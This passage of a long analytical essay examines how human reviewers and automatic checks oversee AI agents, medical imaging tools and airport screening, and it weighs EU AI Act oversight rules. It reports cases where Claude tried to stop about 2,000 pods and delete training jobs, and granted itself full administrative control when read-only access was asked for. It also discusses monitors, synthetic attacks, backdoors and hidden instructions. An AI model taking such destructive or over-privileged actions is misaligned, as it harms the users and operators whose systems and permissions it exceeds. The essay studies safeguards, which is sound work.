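The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for the rare-target effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this work measures how well the same people review an agent's work before and after months of doing it. The reduced connectivity may show only that writing the essay was easier with a model.

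One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to judge, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Their reply is reasonable, but people might still learn over several months which requests deserve attention. Although Anthropic's testers did worse after more prompts, they had only one session.

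Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but not with the objection that these would solve the problem. They point out that reviewers need attention and skill to use them, and that no screen design can make up for a shift that is too long.

### Supporting reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of support:

| Kind of support | Example | Problem it could reduce |
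|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's | Automation bias |
| Fewer, better decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together | Approval fatigue |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Managers look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same | Approval fatigue |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
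| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Vigilance decline |
| Role design | Nobody reviews work that they would benefit from approving | Conflicts of interest |

Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on AI agents. Some have obvious drawbacks. Showing changes together means fewer prompts, but it could hide one dangerous change among 40 harmless ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know managers are timing them could also leave a page open for two minutes without reading it.

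Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the machinery should stop by itself, and automatic systems should fail in ways that are easy to notice. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

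The two papers seem to disagree about planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting known mistakes into an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, and giving a break or more training to those who do not. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because its operators would stop trusting it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a version of the idea as standard practice in airport security, where simulated threats are added to X-ray images of baggage.

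An organisation could probably avoid the loss of trust by telling reviewers about each planted error as soon as they have responded to it, so that they don't blame the agent. Evans and colleagues told radiologists about an added case only if they tried to report it as abnormal. Radiologists who missed a cancer got no feedback, although they needed it most.

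## Dividing the work between automatic checks and people

Software can take over routine checks so that reviewers see fewer harmless requests. It can also examine every item, at any hour, without getting tired. But software makes mistakes, and a person working alongside it helps only if they catch some of them.

### When a second check helps

In Anthropic's experiment, people and auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

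| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode stopped 937 commands (89.0%), and the testers stopped 143, 137 of which auto mode also stopped. Together the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so the testers would have added about half a percentage point.

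The value of a second check depends on how well it does on the items the first one misses. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If their successes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16, or 13.6%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands auto mode allowed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

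Improving the software may sometimes do more than adding a person. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, auto mode missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. These attacks differed from the testers' commands, so the two gains are not strictly comparable.

People and software complement each other better on head scans. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial tools with the radiologists at 67 Moscow hospitals. Of 1,101 scans with bleeding, the tools missed 45 and the radiologists missed 12, but they never missed the same scan.

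Khoruzhaya and colleagues conclude that people and software make different kinds of mistakes, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.5 shared misses (45 × 12 ÷ 1,101), so finding none is unsurprising. The experts who decided which scans showed bleeding had also seen both results, and two reports of "no bleeding" could have made them less likely to notice a bleed that both had missed.

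Combining the two helps even if their mistakes are unrelated, but the hospital has to decide what to do when they disagree. If it counted a scan as a bleed whenever either one flagged it, false alarms would rise from 4 to 297. It could instead have another radiologist read the 354 scans on which they disagreed, about 10% of the total. Those scans include all 57 misses and all 297 false alarms.

### Automatic screening with escalation

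In this arrangement, software checks everything and escalates some items to a person. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If the software blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the others, a person judges about 49 blocked actions instead of all 10,000. About nine of the 49, or 18%, are dangerous, compared with 0.1% before screening.

However, a careless reviewer can undo the software's work. Someone who approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did would let through about eight of the nine, though a warning would presumably make people more careful than the testers, who saw no warnings. Anthropic's "hard deny" rules prevent users from approving some actions in auto mode, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. A user who still wants to take such an action has to switch modes or run the command personally.

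Auto mode also hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This makes sense if the software has been blocking harmless work. If the agent is misbehaving, though, the handoff replaces the automatic check with the user's review, which is weaker, when the stronger check is needed. Anthropic does not report how often these handoffs happen or what users then approve. For an agent with access to valuable data, ending the session might be safer.

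Other software can also decide what to escalate. Fang and colleagues trained five models to check a commercial bleeding detector, so that a radiologist could look more closely at scans where the models disagreed with it. The detector was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans, and at least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of those. On the other 138, all five made the same mistake as the detector, so their agreement would have falsely reassured a radiologist.

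The value of this check also depends on how common bleeding is. Where 5% of scans showed bleeding, the extra check on scans the detector had called clear produced false alarms in 1.4% of cases and improved accuracy by only about 0.4%.

The best field evidence for escalation comes from breast cancer screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it raised an alert only after a radiologist had read the images without help and found nothing wrong.

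Radiologists who used the software saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 when they didn't, and they recalled about the same share of women for more tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference.

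The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random. The trial's software sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) gives the results for 105,915 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 with the usual two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44.2% with the software.

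Finding more cancers does not prove that screening missed fewer, so researchers also look at interval cancers, which appear between screening visits. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Sampling what the software did not flag

When software screens items first, reviewers see only what it flags. If it misses a manipulated item, nobody checks that item and the error goes unrecorded. Reviewers can therefore count false alarms but not misses. For example, the software that Cassani and colleagues tested missed 53% of the images with a pasted-in part, so reviewers who saw only its alerts would never have seen those images.

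The German screening programme still had radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal. They found 20 cancers in 154,891 of these mammograms, or about one in 7,700, and recalled 1,905 women. They may have missed other cancers, so 20 is a minimum. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. The tagged images may have been easier to read, or the radiologists may have hurried because of the tag.

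Random sampling measures the blind spot without anyone reading everything. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, describe how a British company that reads scans remotely for hospitals does this. Its auditors checked 1,315 randomly chosen head scans, looking at each scan before they saw the original report and the tool's result:

| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
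|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged it | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| Tool did not flag it | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |

Auditing only the 165 flagged scans would have shown that 58% of the alerts were right. The auditors also checked the unflagged scans and found that the tool had missed 16 of 112 bleeds, so its sensitivity was about 86%. They considered none of the 16 significant, and radiologists had read every scan. If the tool had cleared scans without a radiologist, the auditors would have been the only people to catch those misses.

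In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (2022), Zia, Fletcher and colleagues found 30 bleeds among 1,226 scans (2.4%) that the software had not flagged at an Australian trauma hospital. The figure at the British hospital was 1.4%. The two hospitals had different patients and tools, so a hospital cannot use another's miss rate as its own.

A random sample can contain no errors even when the full set has some. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers read *n* random items and find nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean scans, the rate is probably below 1%. To show that fewer than one unflagged scan in 10,000 is bad, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 without finding a bad one. Random sampling is therefore good for measuring ordinary mistakes but unlikely to find a few altered scans. Reviewers can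 take extra samples from sources they trust less, as long as they keep those results separate from the random sample.

### Delays and rate limits

A delay gives people time to stop an irreversible action. A rate limit restricts how much a system can do before someone notices. For example, a program could keep deleted files for 30 days, or refuse to delete more than 100 an hour.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude tried to stop programs on about 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software. It also queued deletions that would have shut down AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If auto mode had missed them, a limit of ten pods a minute would have spread the shutdown over more than three hours. Someone who noticed after five minutes could have saved all but about 50 pods.

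The same limit would slow an engineer who had a good reason to stop 2,000 pods. Organisations therefore need exceptions, and each exception gives an attacker something to imitate. A patient attacker can also stay below the limit.

A delay helps only if someone uses the time to review. Cigna's doctors hurried through denials that could have waited for days. Exchanges have shown that automatic pauses can work across a whole market, but we can't tell from this how many wrong medical results or agent actions people would catch during a pause.

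Reviewers may also benefit from postponing some checks. Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest that radiologists verify a tool's alerts at the end of a shift or at set times, to avoid constant interruptions. That might be acceptable for a tiny bleed in a stable patient, but a large one can't wait until the end of a shift.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

A person who reviews a plan makes one decision instead of dozens, but the agent may then depart from the plan. Software can reduce this risk by comparing each step with what the person asked for.

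In an example from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude instead chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode caught the mismatch. The person would have noticed the problem in a permission prompt only if they knew what that role allowed.

There is little field evidence that people are good at judging plans. Claude Code users reject many plans, but the rejections don't measure how many bad plans they approve. Anthropic still recommends human review of the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

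### Showing the raw data beside the result

Checking a result against the raw data takes longer than accepting a summary, and reviewers need easy access to the data. In the Australian hospital, the tool's alerts appeared on separate computers in the reporting rooms. Nine of the 26 radiologists and trainees who answered a survey never used them.

Even with a convenient display, reviewers can miss what a tool flags. The Moscow radiologists had access to the tools' findings but missed 12 bleeds that the tools had flagged. Khoruzhaya and colleagues do not know why. The German software, by contrast, marked the suspicious area on the image and required the radiologist to accept or reject the alert. This may have helped, but neither study compared different displays of the same cases, so they do not show how much the display matters.

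### Planted test items

Airports use planted items to measure how well people inspect baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how the system works:

1. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
2. The security officer decides whether the bag contains a threat.
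3. The software tells the officer about the test item and records whether they found it.
4. The airport calculates each officer's hit rate, the share of test items they found.

This gives officers feedback that they would almost never get from real weapons. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports must take more training and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate is too low. The average hit rate at the airport in this study was 88%.

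The hit rate measures how well officers find real weapons only if the test items look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 test images and estimated that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. Some items seemed to pass through other objects, and a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems were rarer, at 8%, when the item appeared in a bag instead of among loose items in a tray. An officer who learns to spot such flaws could get a high score and still miss a well-hidden weapon.

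Small samples also make scores unreliable. Suppose an airport requires a hit rate of at least 80%. An officer whose true hit rate is 88% would fail about one time in 12 if the airport used only 20 test items, but almost never if it used 200. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results to get a large enough sample, and using a large set of items that represent real threats.

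The organisation also has to collect and analyse the test results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's auditing agency, GAO, tracked how many airports failed to report their test data between 2009 and 2014. GAO recommended that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, collect complete results and analyse them nationally. Without that analysis, a test can still give an officer feedback, but managers cannot use it to see whether screening is getting worse.

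### A separate team that watches totals

A separate team can watch the totals with control charts or cumulative sums. This takes little time per scan, but it requires good records and someone who will respond to an alarm.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a system that tracks how often each chest X-ray tool reports a finding, adjusting for patients' age and sex. The system looks for falls as well as rises, since a tool that stops finding disease produces no complaints about false alarms. The study was a feasibility test and did not show that patients benefited. The system kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data after that, so they could not reanalyse the raw data. A slow change may take longer than 30 days to detect, and investigators need records from before it began.

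Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking how often their five models agree with the detector. A fall in agreement could indicate a problem before anyone knows the correct diagnoses. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, ask policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring after a hospital installs their tools.

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) recommends that monitoring have an owner and "stop rules". Without them, a team could detect a fault and then spend weeks discussing who may switch off the tool.

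### A design for the head-scan tool

Suppose a hospital takes 100 head scans a day and uses a bleeding detector as accurate as the one in the British audit. On an average day, eight or nine scans show bleeding. The tool flags 12 or 13 scans, about seven of them correctly, and misses about one bleed. The hospital could divide the work like this:

| Who | What they check | How often | What they do about a problem |
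|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Digital signature, image type and completeness | Every scan | Sends the scan to a technologist, who traces it |
| First radiologist | The scan, and then the tool's result | Every scan | Corrects the report |
| Second radiologist | Scans that the tool flagged but the first radiologist called clear | About five a day | Calls the treating doctor if there is a bleed |
| Auditor | Random scans that both the tool and the radiologist called clear | 80 a month | Reports any missed bleed to the doctor and the monitoring team |
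| Monitoring team | Totals for each scanner and site, and results of planted tests | Every week | Investigates and alerts the clinical lead |
| Clinical lead | Alarms that meet a stop rule | As they occur | Suspends the tool, and informs staff and the supplier |

The second radiologist is needed because the first may wrongly dismiss a correct alert, as happened in Moscow. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite an average reading time of 8 minutes 25 seconds for a head scan without disease, so five scans would take about 45 minutes a day. If the first radiologist missed 1.1% of bleeds, as in Moscow, and the tool's misses were unrelated to the radiologist's, the second would find one missed bleed about every 13 days.

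That is a lot of work for each bleed, and many of the bleeds would be small. When Zia and colleagues ran a tool over 2,916 scans that radiologists had already reported, it flagged 20 that the reports had called clear. Four of those 20 showed bleeds that the radiologists had missed. In two of those four patients, a later scan showed that the blood had gone, and the other two had no lasting harm. A hospital with few missed bleeds and few radiologists might reasonably limit second readings to emergency patients.

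The first radiologist should read the scan before seeing the tool's result, partly so that the hospital can count the tool's misses. A radiologist who copied the tool's mistakes would make it look more accurate than it is. However, the order of the queue partly reveals the tool's result, because the tool probably flagged a scan that is at the top. The hospital could move a few unflagged scans to the top at random, if this did not delay urgent patients.

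**Random audits.** The auditor looks for bleeds that both the radiologist and the tool missed. If their misses were unrelated, about one in 6,500 of the scans that both called clear would show a bleed. An auditor who checked 80 scans a month, as the Moscow programme did for each tool, would find one about every seven years. Finding two in one year would therefore be strong evidence that the radiologists and the tool were missing the same bleeds. The audit would take about 11 hours a month.

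The hospital could test its radiologists by adding ten old scans with confirmed diagnoses to the queue each week, some with a deliberately wrong result from the tool. This would add about 1.4% to the workload. The software would have to reveal each test as soon as the radiologist finished the report, before a doctor could treat anyone based on it. With ten radiologists, each would see only about 50 tests a year, so the results would measure the department's performance more reliably than any one radiologist's. A few test scans with invalid signatures would show whether staff trace them or click past the warning.

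**Stop rules.** The clinical lead should suspend the tool if any of these happens:

- It misses 17 or more bleeds in a week. The normal average is between eight and nine, and chance alone would produce 17 or more about once in three years. If the tool began to miss twice as many bleeds as usual, this rule would take about two weeks to stop it.
- It gives a new answer for any scan in a fixed set that the hospital runs through it every night. The scans have not changed, so the tool must have.
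- It returns no results for an hour while scans are arriving.
- Several scans fail the signature check and nobody can explain why. The hospital must then check the scans themselves too, because altered images could also mislead radiologists.

Suspending this tool would do limited harm, because radiologists read every scan anyway. They would lose its help with urgent cases and have to rely on doctors to say which patients should come first.

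The hospital should set the weekly limit from its own audit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) combined 51 studies and estimated an average sensitivity of 94.5%. A limit based on that average would be nine misses a week, which the tool in the British audit would reach almost every other week even with no new fault.

As Gaube and colleagues point out, attackers can also target the review process, so the hospital has to protect its logs, test items and stop rules as well as the tool.

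To check that the arrangement works, the hospital should track the number of missed bleeds that second readings and audits find, and the share of planted tests that are caught. If second readers found nothing for two months, when they should have found about five missed bleeds, they might have stopped looking carefully. The planted tests would help show whether they had.

It should also check that the tool speeds up care. After the Australian hospital introduced its tool, the average time to finish a report on a scan with bleeding rose from 67 to 80 minutes. For emergency patients, the average fell from 72 to 68 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospital already reported scans quickly, so the tool could save little time.

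Finally, the hospital should count patients who went home after a "clear" scan and came back within a month with bleeding. Some of these bleeds will be new, so a radiologist has to recheck the first scan. Like interval cancers, these cases can reveal mistakes that the tool, both radiologists and the auditor all missed.

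## Does requiring a human check make a system safer?

Whether a legally required human check makes a system safer depends on what reviewers must do, whether they can do it, and what the organisation would have done without the law. Such laws usually apply before anyone has tested the check, whereas a hospital that chooses its own checks can test them and drop the ones that don't work.

### What the rules require

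The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, credit and public benefits. It does not cover military systems. The current text on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", reject a result, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

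Organisations that use these systems also have duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give those people support. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act deals with manipulation separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, developers need technical measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 14 mentions anomalies but not tampering, so a company could probably comply with both articles without telling any reviewer to look for tampering.

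This division is hard for reviewers to apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for hostile or innocent reasons, and a person looking at one wrong result usually can't tell which.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Systems in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using a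 bleeding detector it bought in 2027 without the Act requiring anyone to oversee it, though medical-device law would still apply.

American and British guidance on data security relies mostly on technical measures. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and several partner agencies, recommends that organisations track where their data came from, use checksums and digital signatures to detect changes, and watch for drift. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, also from 2025, gives people a larger role. It says developers should make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for.

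### The argument for a required check

The case for requiring a human check against manipulation rests on six premises:

1. Manipulation leaves a trace in the system's inputs or outputs.
2. The reviewer sees the trace.
3. The reviewer recognises it as a sign that something is wrong.
4. The reviewer has time to act.
5. The reviewer has the authority to act, and uses it.
6. The reviewer prevents more harm than they cause.

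If all six are true, the check makes the system safer in Gaube and colleagues' sense, meaning that harm becomes less likely or less severe.

The reviewer stops a manipulation only if the first five premises all hold, so modest weaknesses compound. If each premise held 90% of the time when the earlier ones did, the reviewer would stop about 59% of manipulations. At 80%, that would fall to about 33%.

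### Whether the reviewer sees a trace

A manipulation that harms someone has to change something, whether a training example, an input or a result, so there is good reason to expect a trace. A checksum can reveal a change to a single pixel.

Human reviewers may be unable to perceive signs of manipulation. They cannot see adversarial noise in a scan, or a model's preference for owls in a list of numbers it generated. A model with a backdoor may also produce normal outputs until the attacker uses it, so the first visible sign could be the harm itself.

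When manipulation leaves a visible trace, an organisation can often show it to the reviewer easily, for example by displaying the original scan beside the tool's result. Neither this nor a rule that a person must approve every result helps with a small change spread over thousands of scans, or with instructions hidden in parts of a web page that a browser never displays. Someone has to watch the totals across all the scans, and software has to extract the hidden text.

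### Recognising the trace in time

People can recognise manipulation when it is crude or contradicts something they know. One radiologist picked out every scan with a crudely pasted tumour, but in a later study radiologists caught only 45% of AI-generated chest X-rays. People also miss manipulation when they are not looking for danger. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of 1,053 software testers stopped a clearly dangerous command.

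The Act tries to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much. Radiologists who had been warned about tampering still misdiagnosed most of the lung scans from which software had removed a cancer, although that test concerned tampered scans, not automation bias.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would wrongly accept 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 9%. If they made the same mistakes, both would accept 30%, and the second check would add nothing. For two people comparing the same pair of similar faces, the rate is probably somewhere in between. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate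 under the law, and a false match in those areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

Time should be the easiest problem to fix, because most decisions outside war, trading and cyberattacks can wait. Yet Cigna's doctors, who were qualified and had the authority to approve claims, reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. A European regulator could argue that reviewers working at that speed do not oversee a system "effectively", but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum review time.

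### Whether reviewers use their authority

Legal backing is probably the most useful thing a requirement can give a reviewer. An employee who wants to stop a system can point out that the law requires their job to include that power. People sometimes use such power under pressure, as a software maintainer did in the UK AI Security Institute's test by refusing an AI agent's malicious code.

It is easy to give human reviewers authority on paper. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough to document human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible for a tool, but not whether that person has ever stopped it, or what happened to them if they did.

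*AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and then rehired them as contractors to supervise it. These contractors may understand the work better than anyone else at the company. But if their next renewal depends on a manager's goodwill, they may hesitate to stop a system that the manager favours, even if their contract gives them the authority to do so.

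McClune also mentions contractors who graded answers for OpenAI and lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. In such a case, an organisation could believe that a human was doing the checking when it was being done by a second AI system that nobody had tested for the purpose.

### Errors that reviewers add

A reviewer can also stop things that should have gone ahead. Gaube and colleagues distinguish catching some of a system's errors from the more demanding goal of "synergy", in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tends to make results worse when the AI is better at the task than the person.

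How much this matters depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, a check reduces total harm if:

b × s × H > (1 − b) × f × C

Here, *b* is the base rate of bad items, *s* is the reviewer's sensitivity, and *f* is their false-positive rate. *H* is the harm of letting a bad item through, and *C* is the harm of wrongly stopping a good one.

Suppose one item in 1,000 is manipulated, and the reviewer stops 33% of manipulated items and 1% of good ones. Among 3,000 items, the reviewer would stop one of the three manipulated items and about 30 good ones. The check is worthwhile only if letting a manipulated item through does at least 30 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a good one.

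The human check easily passes this test for an AI agent that might delete a customer database, because wrongly blocking a command usually delays the work by a few minutes. The check could fail badly for a diagnosis, because replacing a correct answer with a wrong one may do as much harm as failing to correct a wrong answer.

The result also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. If 5% of items contained ordinary errors and the reviewer caught them at the same rates, the check would be worthwhile even if a missed error did only 60% as much harm as a wrong stop. A human check that is hard to justify for manipulation alone can therefore be easy to justify for ordinary mistakes. An organisation that already has reviewers for ordinary mistakes can ask them to report suspicious items too, with little downside provided that a report doesn't automatically block the item.

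### When a check helps a flawed tool get approved

Green (2021) argues that comparing a system with a human check to the same system without one leaves out an important effect of the rules that require the check. Green surveyed 41 policies that provide for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

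Requiring a human check can do harm even when the check works. Suppose a benefits office that decides claims by hand wrongly refuses 25 in every 1,000. It considers buying a tool that would wrongly refuse 50, of which a reviewer would catch 20. The check makes the tool safer, since wrong refusals fall from 50 to 30. But if the office would not have bought the tool without a reviewer, the requirement has raised wrong refusals from 25 to 30.

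European data protection law shows how a rule can encourage token human involvement. It restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency has a reason to add a person even if that person changes nothing. Regulators expect the person's involvement to be meaningful, but it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it is.

Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

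This proposal has drawbacks. Public review takes time, and an agency with a favourite supplier may present flattering evidence that few citizens can assess. Delay also does harm if the existing process is worse than the new one. If the benefits office wrongly refused 60 claims in 1,000 by hand and the new system would wrongly refuse fewer, each month of review would mean more wrongful refusals.

It is still reasonable to demand evidence, because testing a check need not be expensive. The benefits office could give its reviewers 100 old claims that the tool had wrongly refused, mixed with several hundred correct decisions, and record which decisions they changed. If they caught only 14 of the 100, the office would know not to rely on them. Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too broad to make such a test unnecessary. In Germany's breast screening programme, software alerted radiologists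 to mammograms they had first called normal. They changed their minds after some of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

### When checking means redoing the work

The next objection applies mainly to systems that write. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines AI in policing and distinguishes narrow tools from general-purpose models. A narrow tool does one defined task, such as estimating whether two photographs show the same person. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can attempt almost anything a user describes.

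Relins and Birks think human review can work for narrow tools, which produce a score with a known error rate. An officer adds information the tool couldn't have, such as the suspect's being in hospital that day. The officer only has to decide whether the result makes sense, not check the calculation.

A general-purpose model may instead write the analysis an officer would have written. Relins and Birks argue that to find a mistake in a summary of a long case file, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, which makes the summary unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the tool was supposed to save. They conclude that an organisation cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

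They give several reasons why a quick read is a poor substitute:

- Every sentence in a summary can be true while the whole is misleading, because the model left something out.
- A model's explanation may not reflect what actually produced its answer.
- Persuasive writing is a poor guide to accuracy. They cite a study of 19 language models with nearly 77,000 participants, in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

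They also don't think that organisations can solve this by reserving careful review for high-stakes uses. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

Relins and Birks therefore recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where these are adequate, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is enough evidence of how they behave in police work. An independent body with legal powers would decide when the evidence was sufficient.

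Checking work can take much less time than producing it. Suppose a case file has 200 pages that take two minutes each to read, and a model's summary of it makes 20 factual claims, each with a page number. Reading the whole file takes 400 minutes, while looking up all 20 claims takes about 40. Looking them up will reveal most invented facts.

Checking a summary's statements against the source will not reveal what the summary left out. The reviewer could spend another 40 minutes reading 20 random pages. If the model had omitted something that appeared on only one page, the reviewer would have a 10% chance of reading that page. If it appeared on five pages, the chance of reading at least one would be about 41%. Relins and Birks are right about omissions, which may be what an attacker would aim for, but their argument goes too far when applied to false statements that a reviewer can look up.

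Even an easy, exact check can miss important problems. Relins and Birks cite work by Rein showing that AI-written code that passed automated tests was often still unfit for use.

Another reply is that an organisation can check some of the work thoroughly. If a police force used a model to summarise 1,000 such files, officers could summarise 50 themselves without seeing the model's versions, then compare the two. This would take about 330 hours, compared with about 6,700 to read all the files. The force would lose 5% of the time saved, but could estimate how often the model made serious mistakes.

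This is a good answer to the claim that oversight and efficiency are incompatible, but officers may disagree about what a good summary should include, so some differences will be matters of judgement. The comparison also wouldn't help the people in the other 950 files unless it led the force to fix the tool or stop using it. Police could use this method during the pause that Relins and Birks propose, since it would help produce the evidence they want.

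### Who gets the blame

A required check also exposes the person doing it to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility, even if they had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed or managed it.

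Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. The reactor shut down automatically after a fault in its cooling system. A relief valve opened as planned but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

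The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, which the automatic system had correctly started. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

The operators' intervention made the accident worse, and newspapers soon blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but points to others who helped cause them. Designers had left important readings out of the control room, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that started the accident. A reviewer who sees only an AI agent's summary could likewise be able to intervene but have the wrong information.

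Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

The driver and Uber could both deserve blame. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television programme on a phone, so the driver was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed the job, and a person who monitors a car that nearly always drives itself is likely to become inattentive.

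### Safety and accountability

Some defenders of human checks care less about how many errors reviewers catch. They want a named person to take responsibility for a decision, explain it and hear an appeal. This is accountability, and a check can provide it without improving safety, or improve safety without providing it:

| | The person affected can find out who decided, and appeal | The person affected cannot |
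|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer catches many errors** | A benefits officer reads each file, signs the decision and answers complaints | An anonymous auditor corrects mistakes before the letters go out |
| **Reviewer catches few errors** | An officer signs 1,000 refusals unread, but a tribunal hears appeals | A clerk clicks "approve" and nobody records who it was |

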